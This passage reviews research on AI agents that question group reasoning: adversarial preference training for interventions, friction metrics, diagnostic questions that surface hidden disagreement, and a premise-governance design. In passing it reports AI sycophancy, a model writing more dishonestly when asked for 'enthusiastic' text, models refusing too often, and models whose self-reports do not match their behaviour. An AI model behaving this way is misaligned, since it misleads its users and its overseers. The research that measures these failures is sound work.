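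The example fits the definition badly because its frictive state describes one participant's uncertainty, not a clash between two people. The assumption was also true, since the blocks weigh 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50 grams. It was still reasonable to ask, because the group had not yet weighed everything, but such checks take time whether or not there is a mistake.

### Learning from preferences when good examples are scarce

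Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one kind of preference training. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which developers train the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

A model trained only to maximize preference scores can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model diverges from a reference copy made before this stage of training. KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for a piece of text to the reference copy's, averaged over text the new model generates. It is zero when the two models are identical. If the reference copy generates a question at 10% of opportunities and the new model at 50%, the divergence is about 0.51.

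Recorded conversations contain few good interventions to learn from. DeliData holds the chats of 500 groups solving the card selection task that Shao's agents also tried. Its annotators found an average of 3.46 "probing" utterances per group, meaning utterances that prompt reasoning without adding information. These make up about one utterance in ten, but total only about 1,700 examples. The Weights Task recordings cover just ten groups, with about four interventions each.

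The absence of an intervention is also hard to interpret. A group may pass over a conflict because it does not matter or because nobody noticed it, and the transcript looks the same in both cases. Nath and colleagues expected ordinary preference training to work poorly in this setting because it depends heavily on which examples happen to be in the data.

### A game between two players

Their answer begins with an imaginary game. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $\phi$ a description of a frictive state, and $f$ an intervention. One player, $\pi_\phi$, writes the descriptions and the other, $\pi_f$, writes the interventions:

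$$\min_{\pi_\phi}\max_{\pi_f}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[P(f \succ \phi \mid x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_f\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid\phi,x)+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x)\Big]$$

- $P(f \succ \phi \mid x)$ is the probability that an expert would rather insert the intervention than leave the conflict as it is. The intervention writer tries to raise this. The state writer tries to lower it, so it looks for conflicts that are hard to address well.
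- The middle term charges the intervention writer for straying from the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
- The last term does the same to the state writer. It has a plus sign because the state writer wants the total to be small. Without it, the state writer could invent bizarre conflicts that no question would resolve.

Here $\beta$ is the price of straying, so a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference.

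For a given conflict, the best intervention writer has an exact form:

$$\pi_f^*(f\mid\phi,x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f\mid\phi,x)\,e^{P(f\succ\phi\mid x)/\beta}}{Z(\phi,x)}$$

This has the same form as the earlier formula for sycophancy, with the experts' preference as the reward and $1/\beta$ in place of $\beta$.

The difficulty is $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible text. Nath and colleagues avoid this by solving for the state writer as well, using both solutions to express how strongly experts prefer each of two interventions, and subtracting one expression from the other. The terms containing $Z$ cancel. What remains is a loss that a single model can minimise on stored pairs, where $f_w$ is the preferred intervention and $f_l$ the rejected one:

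$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\beta(\Delta R+\Delta R'))^2\big]$$

$$\Delta R=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_w\mid\phi,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f_w\mid\phi,x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_l\mid\phi,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(f_l\mid\phi,x)}$$

$\Delta R$ measures how far training has shifted the model, $\pi_\theta$, towards the preferred intervention when the model is given the description of the conflict. $\Delta R'$ measures the same shift without the description, as a fallback for cases where the description is poor but the intervention is good.

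The researchers set $\beta$ to 10 and averaged the logarithms over tokens, which are words or parts of words. The loss therefore reaches zero when the two margins add up to 0.1 per token. If each margin contributes half, the odds of a preferred 24-token question over a rejected one of the same length rise a little more than threefold. The loss increases again beyond that point, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

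The derivation is less rigorous than its equations make it look. One step assumes that the trained model stays close to the reference model on average. Another sets the difference in preference to 1, as if experts always wanted the preferred intervention and never the rejected one. The final loss also no longer involves a game, because it uses stored descriptions of conflicts and no opponent searches for harder ones during training.

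### Questions written and scored by GPT-4o

To get enough pairs, Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o read stretches of conversation, describe frictive states, write interventions and score them out of 10. They built three sets:

- **Card conversations.** GPT-4o produced 6,238 pairs from DeliData. Swapping the letters and numbers for others of the same kind gave ten more versions of each, or 68,618 pairs in all. Preferred interventions scored 8.03 on average and rejected ones 3.96. The researchers held out 50 conversations for testing.
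- **Simulated block conversations.** GPT-4o wrote 3,362 conversations between participants with assigned personalities, which yielded about 56,700 training pairs. The averages were 8.48 and 6.01. The researchers held out 54 conversations.
- **Real block conversations.** The ten recorded groups yielded 4,299 pairs, which the researchers kept for testing.

GPT-4o's instructions included the right answers when it wrote the interventions. The simulated conversations also have flaws that real ones could not have. In one, the green and purple blocks balance on the scale, but a moment later the purple one is heavier, and none of the simulated participants remarks on it.

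Two undergraduates compared 50 pairs of interventions from the card test data and 50 from the block test data, choosing the one in each pair that would better provoke reflection and help the group advance without giving it the solution. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.92 for the cards and 0.58 for the blocks. But when they rated the interventions on qualities such as specificity, they agreed little on the cards and hardly at all on the blocks. Nath and colleagues take the kappas as support for GPT-4o's labels, though they do not report how often the students chose the intervention that GPT-4o had preferred.

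### Comparison with other training methods

All the trained models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate preferred interventions. The others were DPO, a relative called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which also aims at a fixed margin, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a separate reward model. GPT-4o then compared each model's interventions with those of the fine-tuned model and chose the better one. The table shows how often each method won.

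| Test conversations | PPO | IPO | DPO | Nath and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 68.9% | 70.1% | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| Blocks, simulated | 73.6% | 83.0% | 82.9% | 91.5% |
| Blocks, real | 76.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% | 90.9% |

The result on real block conversations is encouraging because the model trained only on tidy simulated ones, without the fragments and hesitations of real speech. But its lead over DPO on the real conversations is smaller than the standard error of either figure. GPT-4o also rated DPO's questions higher for practical guidance, though lower for provoking thought.

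In head-to-head comparisons judged by a reward model, the new method beat DPO 73% to 76% of the time. A version trained without the description of the conflict did almost as well, winning 70% to 76%. The full method did much better than that version in most comparisons with IPO and PPO, so the description probably helps, but it does not explain the advantage over DPO.

These comparisons also don't test the original concern about scarce data, since every method trained on GPT-4o's plentiful examples and saw its descriptions of conflicts. The judges are not independent, because GPT-4o had found the conflicts, written the interventions and scored them before it judged the results, and the reward model had learned from GPT-4o's preferences. The paper also does not compare the small model with the obvious alternative of having GPT-4o write the questions itself.

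No participant answered the questions. In one test conversation, three people had just agreed to turn over E and 5, the right answer. The trained model generated a description of them as neglecting the direction from even numbers to vowels, which does not need checking, and a question about whether the rule might also hold for odd numbers. A group that took this seriously could have abandoned its correct answer.

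### Teams made of language models

In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) placed the trained models in simulated teams to see what happens after an intervention. Copies of GPT-4o-mini played the participants in 50 conversations per task, each lasting ten turns with an intervention in every turn.

Teammates may change an agent's suggestion before acting on it. For example, an agent may propose turning over an odd-numbered card, and a teammate may agree but add an even-numbered one, which spoils the answer. Ordinary preference training does not account for such reinterpretation, so the researchers ran a second condition in which the simulated participants were told to acknowledge each intervention but not act on it. In the table, the figure before each slash is for ordinary teams and the figure after it is for teams told to resist. "Imitation" means copying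 expert behaviour over whole conversations.

| Training method | Card puzzle fully solved | Possible card claims agreed | Block claims agreed at the end | Block claims wrong, average per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nath and colleagues' method | 48.5% / 52.6% | 20.1% / 19.6% | 5.1 / 8.3 | 7.1% / 7.8% |
| DPO | 41.8% / 42.8% | 20.9% / 20.1% | 5.7 / 5.8 | 16.6% / 8.4% |
| Imitation | 36.9% / 47.4% | 21.0% / 17.9% | 5.2 / 4.2 | 9.4% / 6.5% |
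| PPO | 40.9% / 38.2% | 18.0% / 18.1% | 3.8 / 5.2 | 7.0% / 13.4% |
| IPO | 35.2% / 39.1% | 20.5% / 19.2% | 3.8 / 4.2 | 14.0% / 6.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.5% / 28.3% | 20.4% / 17.8% | 4.3 / 3.9 | 12.4% / 9.9% |

DPO's teams agreed on slightly more about the cards than the new method's teams, but solved the puzzle less often. In the ordinary block task, they also shared more beliefs, and the proportion that were wrong was more than twice as high, which suggests that more common ground can mean more shared mistakes. When the researchers discounted each team's block claims for errors, DPO still scored slightly higher in the ordinary condition (4.9 against 4.6). The new method had a clear lead only among teams told to resist (7.8 against 5.3).

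Oddly, telling teams to disregard the advice improved their results with the new method on both tasks. The researchers suggest that resisting teams restated and refined the same claims until they settled on them. Even if they are right, it is unclear how much the content of the interventions mattered. Some of the increase could also reflect how often participants repeated themselves, because GPT-4o extracted the shared claims from the conversations.

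Every team in the experiment had an intervention agent. Under every method, teams improved on their members' first answers. In the ordinary card task, they gained 18 to 26 points on a score that gives partial credit. The simulated participants might have improved just by talking to one another, so the results compare ways of training an agent but do not show that having one helps.

The lead on the card puzzle is also less certain than it looks. The paper reports a standard error of one point for the 48.5%, which seems to treat many observations from the same team as independent. If each of 50 teams counted once, the standard error would be about seven points, roughly the size of the gap between the new method and DPO.

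No one appears to have published a trial of the trained model with live human teams, and both papers list human studies as future work. Related research has concentrated on the AI teammates. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) trains them partly by calculating how likely a teammate would be to give the same reply if told that the interventions were useless. If the probability does not change, the intervention did not influence the reply. Human teammates may ignore a question, resent it or answer it carelessly, as the seniors did with the AI's objections in the experiment on unequal groups. GPT-4o-mini may not be a reliable guide to how often they would do so.

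### Measuring resistance to a new claim

The training method describes conflicts in ordinary English. Obiso, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue*, tried to put a number on them. They define friction as a person's resistance to absorbing a new claim, and take it to be proportional to

$$1-\text{alignment}$$

In the simplest version, a claim's alignment is the fraction of situations the person considers possible where the claim is true and consistent with the evidence. If the manager thinks the school year could go ten ways, and schools buy in April in only one of them, the claim "schools buy in April" has an alignment of 0.1 and a friction of 0.9.

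For the block task, Obiso and colleagues write beliefs as lists of numbers, one per block, and measure the alignment of two lists as the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose someone believes that the red and blue blocks each weigh 10 grams, written as [10, 10, 0, 0, 0]. A teammate asks about the blue block, "What if it's not 10 grams?", written as [0, −10, 0, 0, 0]. The cosine is about −0.71. With the simplest settings, the update subtracts about 71% of the 10 and leaves 2.93 for the blue block, which is a degree of belief, not a weight in grams.

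In the paper's example, the scale has just shown that the two blocks balance, and the question gives no evidence against this, so a careful reasoner's belief would hardly change. The formula may describe how people waver when challenged, but it would be a poor guide to how much they should change their minds.

Obiso and colleagues tested the formula on four of the ten recorded groups by predicting the final beliefs of the member who spoke least. For each group, a statistical model learned from the other three how to turn belief lists into weights, then made its predictions. With only the last belief list as input, the typical error was 2 to 3 grams for three of the groups and nearly 8 for the other, which had a short, sparse conversation. However, all the groups had found the correct weights, so a program that ignored the conversation and repeated the answer from the other three groups would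 have made no errors. The test therefore cannot show that the formula tracks what people believe, which would require groups that ended up with different beliefs.

### Errors that everybody shares

The most serious limitation is that a frictive state, by definition, requires two people to disagree. If the manager and her colleagues all wrongly assume that schools buy in September, there is no conflict to find. Obiso and colleagues' measure has the same gap, because a claim that everyone accepts meets no resistance unless somebody brings in evidence against it. Their procedure for reducing friction stops once the average is low enough, and a team can reach that point by agreeing on a mistake. Disagreement that people keep to themselves is just as hard to detect from a transcript.

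In practice, the trained model sometimes questions things that nobody has disputed, because GPT-4o's labels include doubts and untested assumptions as well as open conflicts. But the prompt for the card task explained that people commonly forget to check odd-numbered cards, and with that hint a model can challenge a group that unanimously makes this mistake. Someone could write an equivalent hint for the launch plan only if they already suspected that schools buy at another time of year. The trained model also missed a contradiction between two weighings that the simulated team had accepted. It asked whether the green block might weigh 15 or 25 grams and repeated the team's conclusion that the block weighed less than 30.

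Asking more questions would catch more shared errors, but would also interrupt more groups that are right. Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could halt a collaboration, and suggest limiting how often the agent may speak or letting it intervene only when the task seems likely to fail. They have not tested either rule, and because their agent speaks in every turn, their results don't show whether it can judge when to stay silent.

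*Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026) presents a broader theory that may not require open disagreement. It treats clarification, verification and information seeking as productive friction, worth a short delay if they reduce the risk of failure later. A training score based on this idea need not measure the risk exactly, as long as it ranks possible interventions in the right order. It could reward a model for asking when schools buy, even if everyone agrees. But if whoever supplies the ranking also assumes September, the question about April will score no better than a trivial one.

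## Finding disagreement that nobody voiced: diagnostic questions after a conversation

In an invented example from *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a technical lead tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it," and the engineer agrees. The lead means the original Torch, a machine-learning library for the Lua programming language, because the client's old code uses it. The engineer spends the week on PyTorch, its modern successor. The paper uses this example to introduce the "illusion of alignment," in which a conversation ends in apparent agreement although the participants still differ on goals, assumptions or plans. "Alignment" here means agreement between participants, not the fit between an AI's values and human ones.

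Neither person hesitated or objected, so a system that waits for visible conflict would find nothing to question. They would have mentioned the disagreement if they had known about it, so asking them whether they disagree would not reveal it either. This argument doesn't cover people who notice a disagreement and keep quiet, as juniors may in front of seniors, but it fits the Torch case well.

### Same words, different meanings

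People seldom check what others mean, partly because they overestimate how many share their understanding. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. The researchers estimated from the answers that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning. Across most levels of actual agreement, participants expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where hardly anyone did.

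These variants do not show how often differences in meaning cause trouble, since two people who disagree about finches can still plan a walk together. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) studies a task where such differences do cause trouble. One person guides another along a route, but their maps differ slightly. If a landmark appears twice on the guide's map and once on the follower's, the guide can mean one place while the follower heads for another, and both carry on confidently. People misunderstood 216 of the 3,466 references in the data, about 6%. The rate among all references was probably lower, because the published breakdown contains only misunderstood references and ones still marked as pending.

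Liu and colleagues sorted 116 hidden disagreements that participants had confirmed after real meetings. The largest group, 32%, came from different standards for judging whether a goal had been met. For instance, the manager and a colleague could both want the September launch to "go well", with one thinking of fifty sales and the other of a month without complaints. Another 21% concerned how to do the work, and 16% concerned what the task included. Only 18% came from a term with two meanings, as in the Torch example.

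### From a transcript to a question

Liu and colleagues look for these differences in what people answer after a conversation, since the transcript does not show them. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript and the participants' public roles, and writes a few multiple-choice questions about points on which they seemed to agree.
2. Each participant answers alone, according to their own understanding.
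3. If two participants choose different options, the question has turned up a possible disagreement.
4. The participants look at the questions that split them and discard any that repeat another question, cover something they had already discussed, or offer options that do not really differ.

Formally, the hidden disagreements in a conversation $\tau$ are the issues on which at least two participants would commit themselves differently:

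$$M(\tau)=\{\iota : c_i(\iota)\neq c_j(\iota)\ \text{for some}\ i\neq j\}$$

Here $c_i(\iota)$ is what participant $i$ would commit to on issue $\iota$ once the conversation is over.

Participants choose from fixed options, so a computer can detect disagreement by checking whether they picked the same letter, and the model never judges whether they disagree. If they answered in their own words, someone would have to judge whether "soon" and "by Friday" mean the same thing. The model still has considerable influence because it writes the questions and divides the possible answers into options.

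One dialogue from the researchers' benchmark shows how much the options matter. Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, work on software that looks for insider trading by mapping links between people and trades. Analysts complain that it keeps flagging the same story. Nina asks whether they can "refresh the graph" before the following week without changing how the product behaves, if possible, and Leo says yes. A model trained for the task later asks what each of them assumed the refresh would do:

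- A: update the data and leave the product's behaviour the same.
- B: change how the graph represents shared events, even if the product then behaves slightly differently.
- C: replace the whole process that builds the graph.

Nina chooses A and Leo chooses B. She expects him to rerun the existing system on cleaner data, but he plans to rewrite part of the system. GPT-5.4 generated a question about the same phrase, but one of the answer options combined new data with new logic. Both participants chose that option, so their disagreement stayed hidden.

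### The benchmark

Nina and Leo are fictional, like everyone in the benchmark. Nobody can extract a complete list of hidden disagreements from a real transcript, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 invent pairs of participants with private goals and unstated assumptions. The model gave each pair two to four disagreements and wrote a conversation in which neither person said explicitly what they meant. The test set has 300 dialogues. Gemini 3 Flash then answered the questions as the participants, and GPT-5.4 judged which differences in their answers were genuine and hidden.

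The main score is F1, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of questions that reveal a planted disagreement, leaving out those that reveal a genuine one nobody planted. Recall is the share of planted disagreements that the questions reveal. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For Nina and Leo, the trained model generated five questions. Four revealed the four planted disagreements and the fifth was a repeat, so precision was 80%, recall 100% and F1 89%. A model that generated fifty questions might also reveal all four disagreements, but its low precision would reduce its F1 score.

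These are GPT-5.4's average scores on the test set:

| What GPT-5.4 did | What it could read | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed hidden disagreements | Transcript and public roles | 32.2% |
| Wrote questions | Transcript and public roles | 49.5% |
| Wrote questions | The same, plus participants' private thoughts during the conversation | 74.1% |
| Wrote questions | The same, plus their private goals and assumptions instead | 82.0% |
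| Wrote questions | All of the above | 84.4% |

All nine models tested did better when they wrote questions than when they listed disagreements. This may be because the model only has to include the right alternatives in a question, and the participants then supply the information the model lacks.

The jump to above 80% suggests that the models mainly lack information, not reasoning ability. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 28.0% from the transcript and roles but 76.4% with all the private material, well above GPT-5.4 without it. A more capable model might guess better from people's roles, but it still could not know what they left unsaid. The result is less surprising given that GPT-5.4 had invented each person's assumptions and the planted disagreements together, so reading the assumptions comes close to reading the answers.

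#### A small model trained to ask

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate GPT-5.4's successful questions from 300 training dialogues, then used reinforcement learning on 1,200 dialogues, with F1 as the reward. Its score rose from 28.0% to 51.8%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 49.5%, although that gap could easily be due to chance (p = .14).

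The scoring also looks too inconsistent to support fine distinctions. In the dialogue between Nina and Leo, the judge credited the trained model for revealing two planted disagreements, but rejected GPT-5.4's questions about the same two on the grounds that the transcript had already partly revealed them. It was inconsistent in the same way about one disagreement in the only other dialogue the paper prints in full. Whether a transcript reveals a disagreement should not depend on which model asks about it. Two dialogues are too few to show how often this happened across the 300.

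The trained model's misses also show the limits of guessing at hidden disagreements. In that second dialogue, two people at an investment firm agree on an "internal pilot", but one means a simulated portfolio and the other means investing the firm's own money. Nothing in the conversation pointed to this difference, and none of the model's questions brought it out.

Real meetings are a better test than the benchmark. The benchmark's training and test dialogues came from the same process, so high scores might partly reflect familiarity with the kinds of disagreement that GPT-5.4 tends to invent.

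### Eighteen real meetings

Liu and colleagues recorded 18 working meetings, mostly about research and software, with 43 participants in total and an average length of 35 minutes. Three models each wrote a set of questions from each transcript, this time without information about people's roles. Participants answered all three sets separately, without knowing which model had written which. They then saw the questions on which their answers had differed, and each said whether the difference was a genuine hidden disagreement.

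The trained model's questions revealed 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, but this counts any disagreement that at least one participant called genuine. The number falls under stricter rules:

| Who had to call it genuine | Qwen3-8B before training | GPT-5.4 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one participant | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| A majority | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Everyone | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

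The researchers prefer the loosest rule because sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation will recognise the disagreement. That is reasonable, but a colleague who denies the disagreement may be right that the meeting had settled the matter. The questions seem to have turned up between one and three hidden disagreements per meeting. The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 was statistically significant under all three rules, which is stronger evidence for the training than the benchmark. In a blind vote, 27 of the 43 participants also chose the trained model's questions as the best.

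Together, the three models found 87 distinct disagreements, or nearly five per meeting, after GPT-5.4 merged the duplicates. The trained model found just over half of them. Nobody knows how many all three missed, so the study gives no true recall rate, and a team may still disagree even when its members give the same answers to a set of questions.

The participants are also imperfect judges. They had to choose an option for every question, so someone who had never thought about an issue may have formed a view on the spot and then seen that it differed from a colleague's. The question would then have helped create the disagreement, which might still be worth discussing but would not show that people had left the meeting wrongly believing they agreed. The protocol also didn't ask people beforehand whether they thought they agreed, so some of the confirmed disagreements could be matters they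 knew they had left open.

The study ended with a survey, so it cannot show how many of these disagreements would have caused trouble. The Torch misunderstanding wastes a week, but a disagreement about the layout of an internal report might waste five minutes, which is less time than a team of four would spend answering the questions.

### Teams of AI agents

Liu and colleagues studied teams of AI agents solving tasks with known answers, which let them measure results. Each team discussed a problem as usual, then each agent answered diagnostic questions separately. If the answers differed, the agents saw each other's choices and reasons and had to discuss the assumptions behind them before finishing.

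The problems were 65 hidden profile tasks, in which each agent held some of the facts, and 148 programming tasks. With teams built on Qwen3-8B, questions from the trained model raised the success rate from 24.6% to 35.4% on the hidden profile tasks and from 21.6% to 25.0% on the programming tasks.

More discussion could have caused this improvement by itself, so the researchers compared other ways of prompting it. In one, the agents looked for hidden disagreements on their own, without questions. These are the results for the hidden profile tasks:

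| After the first discussion | Extra rounds, on average | Tasks solved, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0 | 16 |
| Agents looked for disagreements themselves | 7.45 | 17 |
| Questions from Qwen3-8B before training | 1.57 | 18 |
| Questions from the trained model | 1.74 | 23 |

More than seven extra rounds of talk gained one task. The trained model's questions gained seven tasks and the untrained model's gained two, though both led to almost the same amount of extra discussion. The content of the questions therefore seems to matter more than the delay.

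A difference of five tasks could be due to chance, but the result is more convincing because the trained model's questions also beat the untrained model's on the programming tasks, and on both sets of tasks with teams built on two stronger models. For example, teams of GPT-5.4 agents went from 66.2% to 73.8% on the hidden profile tasks with the trained model's questions, and to 67.7% with the untrained model's.

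On the hidden profile tasks, the questions may have helped simply because an agent that explains its choice may mention a fact the others lack. That is useful too, but it is closer to good facilitation than to revealing different interpretations, such as two people meaning different things by "Torch".

### Who sees the answers

The benchmark suggests that giving the model more private information is the surest way to find more hidden disagreements. In an office, this could mean letting it read people's messages and notes, which would make the tool much more intrusive.

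Liu and colleagues warn against analysing conversations, as an employer might, without everyone's knowledge and equal access to the results. They also warn against writing questions that manufacture disagreement, and against using the results in hiring, pay or performance reviews, because the model only guesses at people's private aims. They recommend getting everyone's consent, showing all participants the questions and results, and treating a difference as a reason to talk. Their planned licence would prohibit surveillance, but they acknowledge that no licence can fully prevent it.

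These conditions also affect whether the method works. An engineer who thinks a manager will see the answers has good reason to choose the option the manager would like, and the disagreement stays hidden.

### Testing a person and an AI assistant

Liu and colleagues tested people with people and AIs with AIs, but not a person with an AI. Misunderstandings do occur between people and AIs. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions between developers and AI coding agents, and extracted 16,118 episodes where a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, but the agent took it to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. The study could count only misunderstandings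 that developers noticed and mentioned in the chat.

People may also catch fewer misunderstandings with an AI than with another person. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research showing that in ordinary conversation, someone stops to clear up a problem about once every 1.4 minutes. *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* (Corti and Gillespie, 2016) found that people talking to the chatbot Cleverbot were more likely to stop and clear up problems when it appeared to be human. Cleverbot was far less capable than current assistants, so the size of the difference may have changed.

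A diagnostic question could reveal the disagreement about the September launch. After the planning conversation, the manager and the chatbot would each answer the question "What do you expect to happen in September?" The manager would choose "we start selling", and the chatbot, if it answered in line with its schedule, would choose "pupils first open the software".

The main difficulty with diagnostic questions is that an AI's answer may not be good evidence of what it will do, whereas a person's answer reasonably is. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' reports of their own behaviour with people's ratings of that behaviour and found almost no relation on average (r = .09). Those questions were about general habits, such as refusing too often, and a model may do better on a question about one particular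 plan. A test should check this by having the assistant carry out the plan, then asking raters who have not seen its answer which option the work fits.

Checking the work also guards against a definition that sounds right but does not match what the model does. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, found that asking Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" text made its writing more dishonest 97% of the time. The model is old and small, but its users could have agreed with it about what "enthusiastic" means and still got text they did not want.

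The assistant also has to answer without seeing the person's choice, or a sycophantic assistant may copy it. The researchers should put each question to several fresh copies of the assistant, all with the same transcript. If half choose one option and half another, the assistant has no settled interpretation for the person to disagree with, and the plan needs clarifying anyway. The simulated participants in the benchmark gave the same answer about 97% of the time, but they had private assumptions in writing to draw on. An ordinary assistant may have only the conversation, its developer's instructions and whatever it learned in training.

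Finally, the test needs a comparison group that spends the same time rereading the plan, and a measure of whether people end up with what they wanted. Otherwise, a long list of differing answers could look like success even if none of the differences mattered. The test also needs some questions whose answers the researchers can check, because a person and an assistant who share a mistake will give matching answers.

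## Blocking action on untested premises: the premise governance proposal

A team can learn from diagnostic questions that its plan rests on a disputed claim and still carry out the plan. Jain proposes a design called premise governance that would make this harder. A program would record the claims that justify a pending decision and hold the decision back while any claim that matters is unsettled. His February 2026 position paper describes no working system and reports no trial, so the benefits it lists are predictions.

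Jain's proposal concerns decisions that have disputed goals, take a long time to show results and are hard to reverse. A programmer can run a test to check whether an AI's code works, but a teacher deciding whether a pupil is ready to move on has no such test. The eventual result is also a poor guide, since a badly reasoned decision can turn out well. Jain therefore wants people to judge such decisions by the premises and standards of evidence behind them at the time.

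### How the design works

The system stores each premise as a separate entry instead of leaving it in a chat. The launch plan might have an entry reading "schools buy software in September", with links to the evidence and to the actions that depend on the premise, and a history of every change. The expert's goals, limits and standards of evidence are entries too. The entries are stored outside the language model, which can propose changes but cannot make them, because fixed rules accept or refuse each proposal.

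Every premise has one of four statuses:

- **Draft:** someone has put the premise forward, but nobody has established it.
- **Contested:** a person or a piece of evidence has called it into question.
- **Committed:** the evidence meets the expert's threshold, and the premise does not conflict with any constraint the expert has already committed to.
- **Rejected:** the premise has failed, and nothing may rest on it.

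The central rule is that an action may proceed only if every load-bearing premise it depends on is committed, or if the expert explicitly overrides the block and the system logs the risk.

Jain defines a discrepancy as a conflict between the record and what someone later observes or says, if resolving that conflict could change the decision. He sorts discrepancies into three types, each with its own repair. The last column applies them to the launch plan.

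| Type | What the clash concerns | Repair | Launch plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological | Goals, limits and priorities | Reframe: revise the goal or priority | The manager wants sales this year, but the owner wants a small trial |
| Epistemic | Beliefs about causes and expected results | Investigate: run a test that could tell the explanations apart | The plan expects orders in September, but last year's came in April |
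| Procedural | Standards of evidence, roles and rules for deciding | Negotiate: agree on what would be enough | The plan treats the word of two friendly head teachers as proof |

The assistant shows a "decision slice" because nobody could read the whole record in the middle of a working day. The slice contains the premise in question, the evidence against it, what would change if it were false, and one or two ways forward. Jain describes it as a cognitive forcing function that works by focusing the user's attention rather than by adding friction. Like the orange highlights in the MIT experiment on generated text, it points to a particular weak spot.

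### A pupil who passes the drills

In Jain's example, a physics teacher called Dr. Di uses an AI assistant called Lev to prepare exercises on Newton's third law for her student Ty. The law states that when one body pushes another, the second pushes back equally hard in the opposite direction.

1. Dr. Di asks for practice questions and sets a target of at least 80% on routine ones. Ty scores 85%, and she prepares to move him on to harder material.
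2. Moving him on depends on the premise "drill score implies transfer", meaning that a pupil who does well on drills can use the idea elsewhere. It enters the record as a draft, so the block already applies.
3. In class, Ty cannot explain why the forces are equal and opposite. He also cannot apply the law in a new setting, such as swimming instead of collisions. The premise is now contested.
4. Lev shows Dr. Di a slice with her objective (understanding that transfers), the premise, its status and a test. Ty is to teach the idea back, marked against a rubric, and answer a question set in a slightly unfamiliar situation.
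5. Success would allow the premise to become committed. Ty turns out to be able to carry out the procedures but not to justify them, so the premise is rejected.
6. Dr. Di teaches the explanation first and postpones the harder material.

The paper is inconsistent about the third step. In its slice, the premise is marked as contested before the test, but in a later passage it becomes contested only when Ty fails to teach the idea back.

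The example also raises doubts about how discrepancies are sorted into types. Jain calls this one procedural because drill accuracy is the wrong evidence for mastery. The repair for a procedural discrepancy is negotiation, but Lev proposes a test, which is the repair for an epistemic discrepancy. "Drill score implies transfer" can be read equally well as a claim of fact or a standard of evidence. Jain says the type follows automatically from the kind of entry in the record, but somebody has to choose the kind of entry first.

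A more serious difficulty is that Ty met Dr. Di's standard. She asked for 80% and he scored 85%, so a program that only enforced her threshold would have let him through. The block worked because the record also contained a premise connecting the score to her real goal. Jain has Lev ask Dr. Di at the start what counts as mastery and what evidence she needs, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will think of that premise.

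### When a challenge is worth its cost

Jain's assistant challenges a premise only when the answer could change the decision and the expected benefit of finding out outweighs the burden. Questioning every premise would delay decisions as indiscriminately as a compulsory pause on every suggestion.

In a hypothetical case, a premise is 30% likely to be false, acting on it if it is false leads to 10 hours of rework, and a one-hour check catches 80% of false premises. Acting without the check leads to an average of 3 hours of rework (0.3 × 10). The check lowers the chance of acting on a false premise to 6% (0.3 × 0.2) and the average rework to 0.6 hours. It therefore saves an average of 2.4 hours of rework and takes one hour, so it is worth doing. With the other figures unchanged, it would not be worth doing if the premise were less than 12.5% likely to be false.

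This assumes that the check never rejects a true premise. If it wrongly rejected one true premise in ten, and each false alarm wasted 5 hours, the net gain would fall from 1.4 hours to about 1.05.

Jain takes the principle from decision theory and cites Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, who turned it into a procedure for AI agents. For each possible question $q$, the agent estimates

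$$\text{net value}(q) = V_{\text{after}}(q) - V_{\text{now}} - c$$

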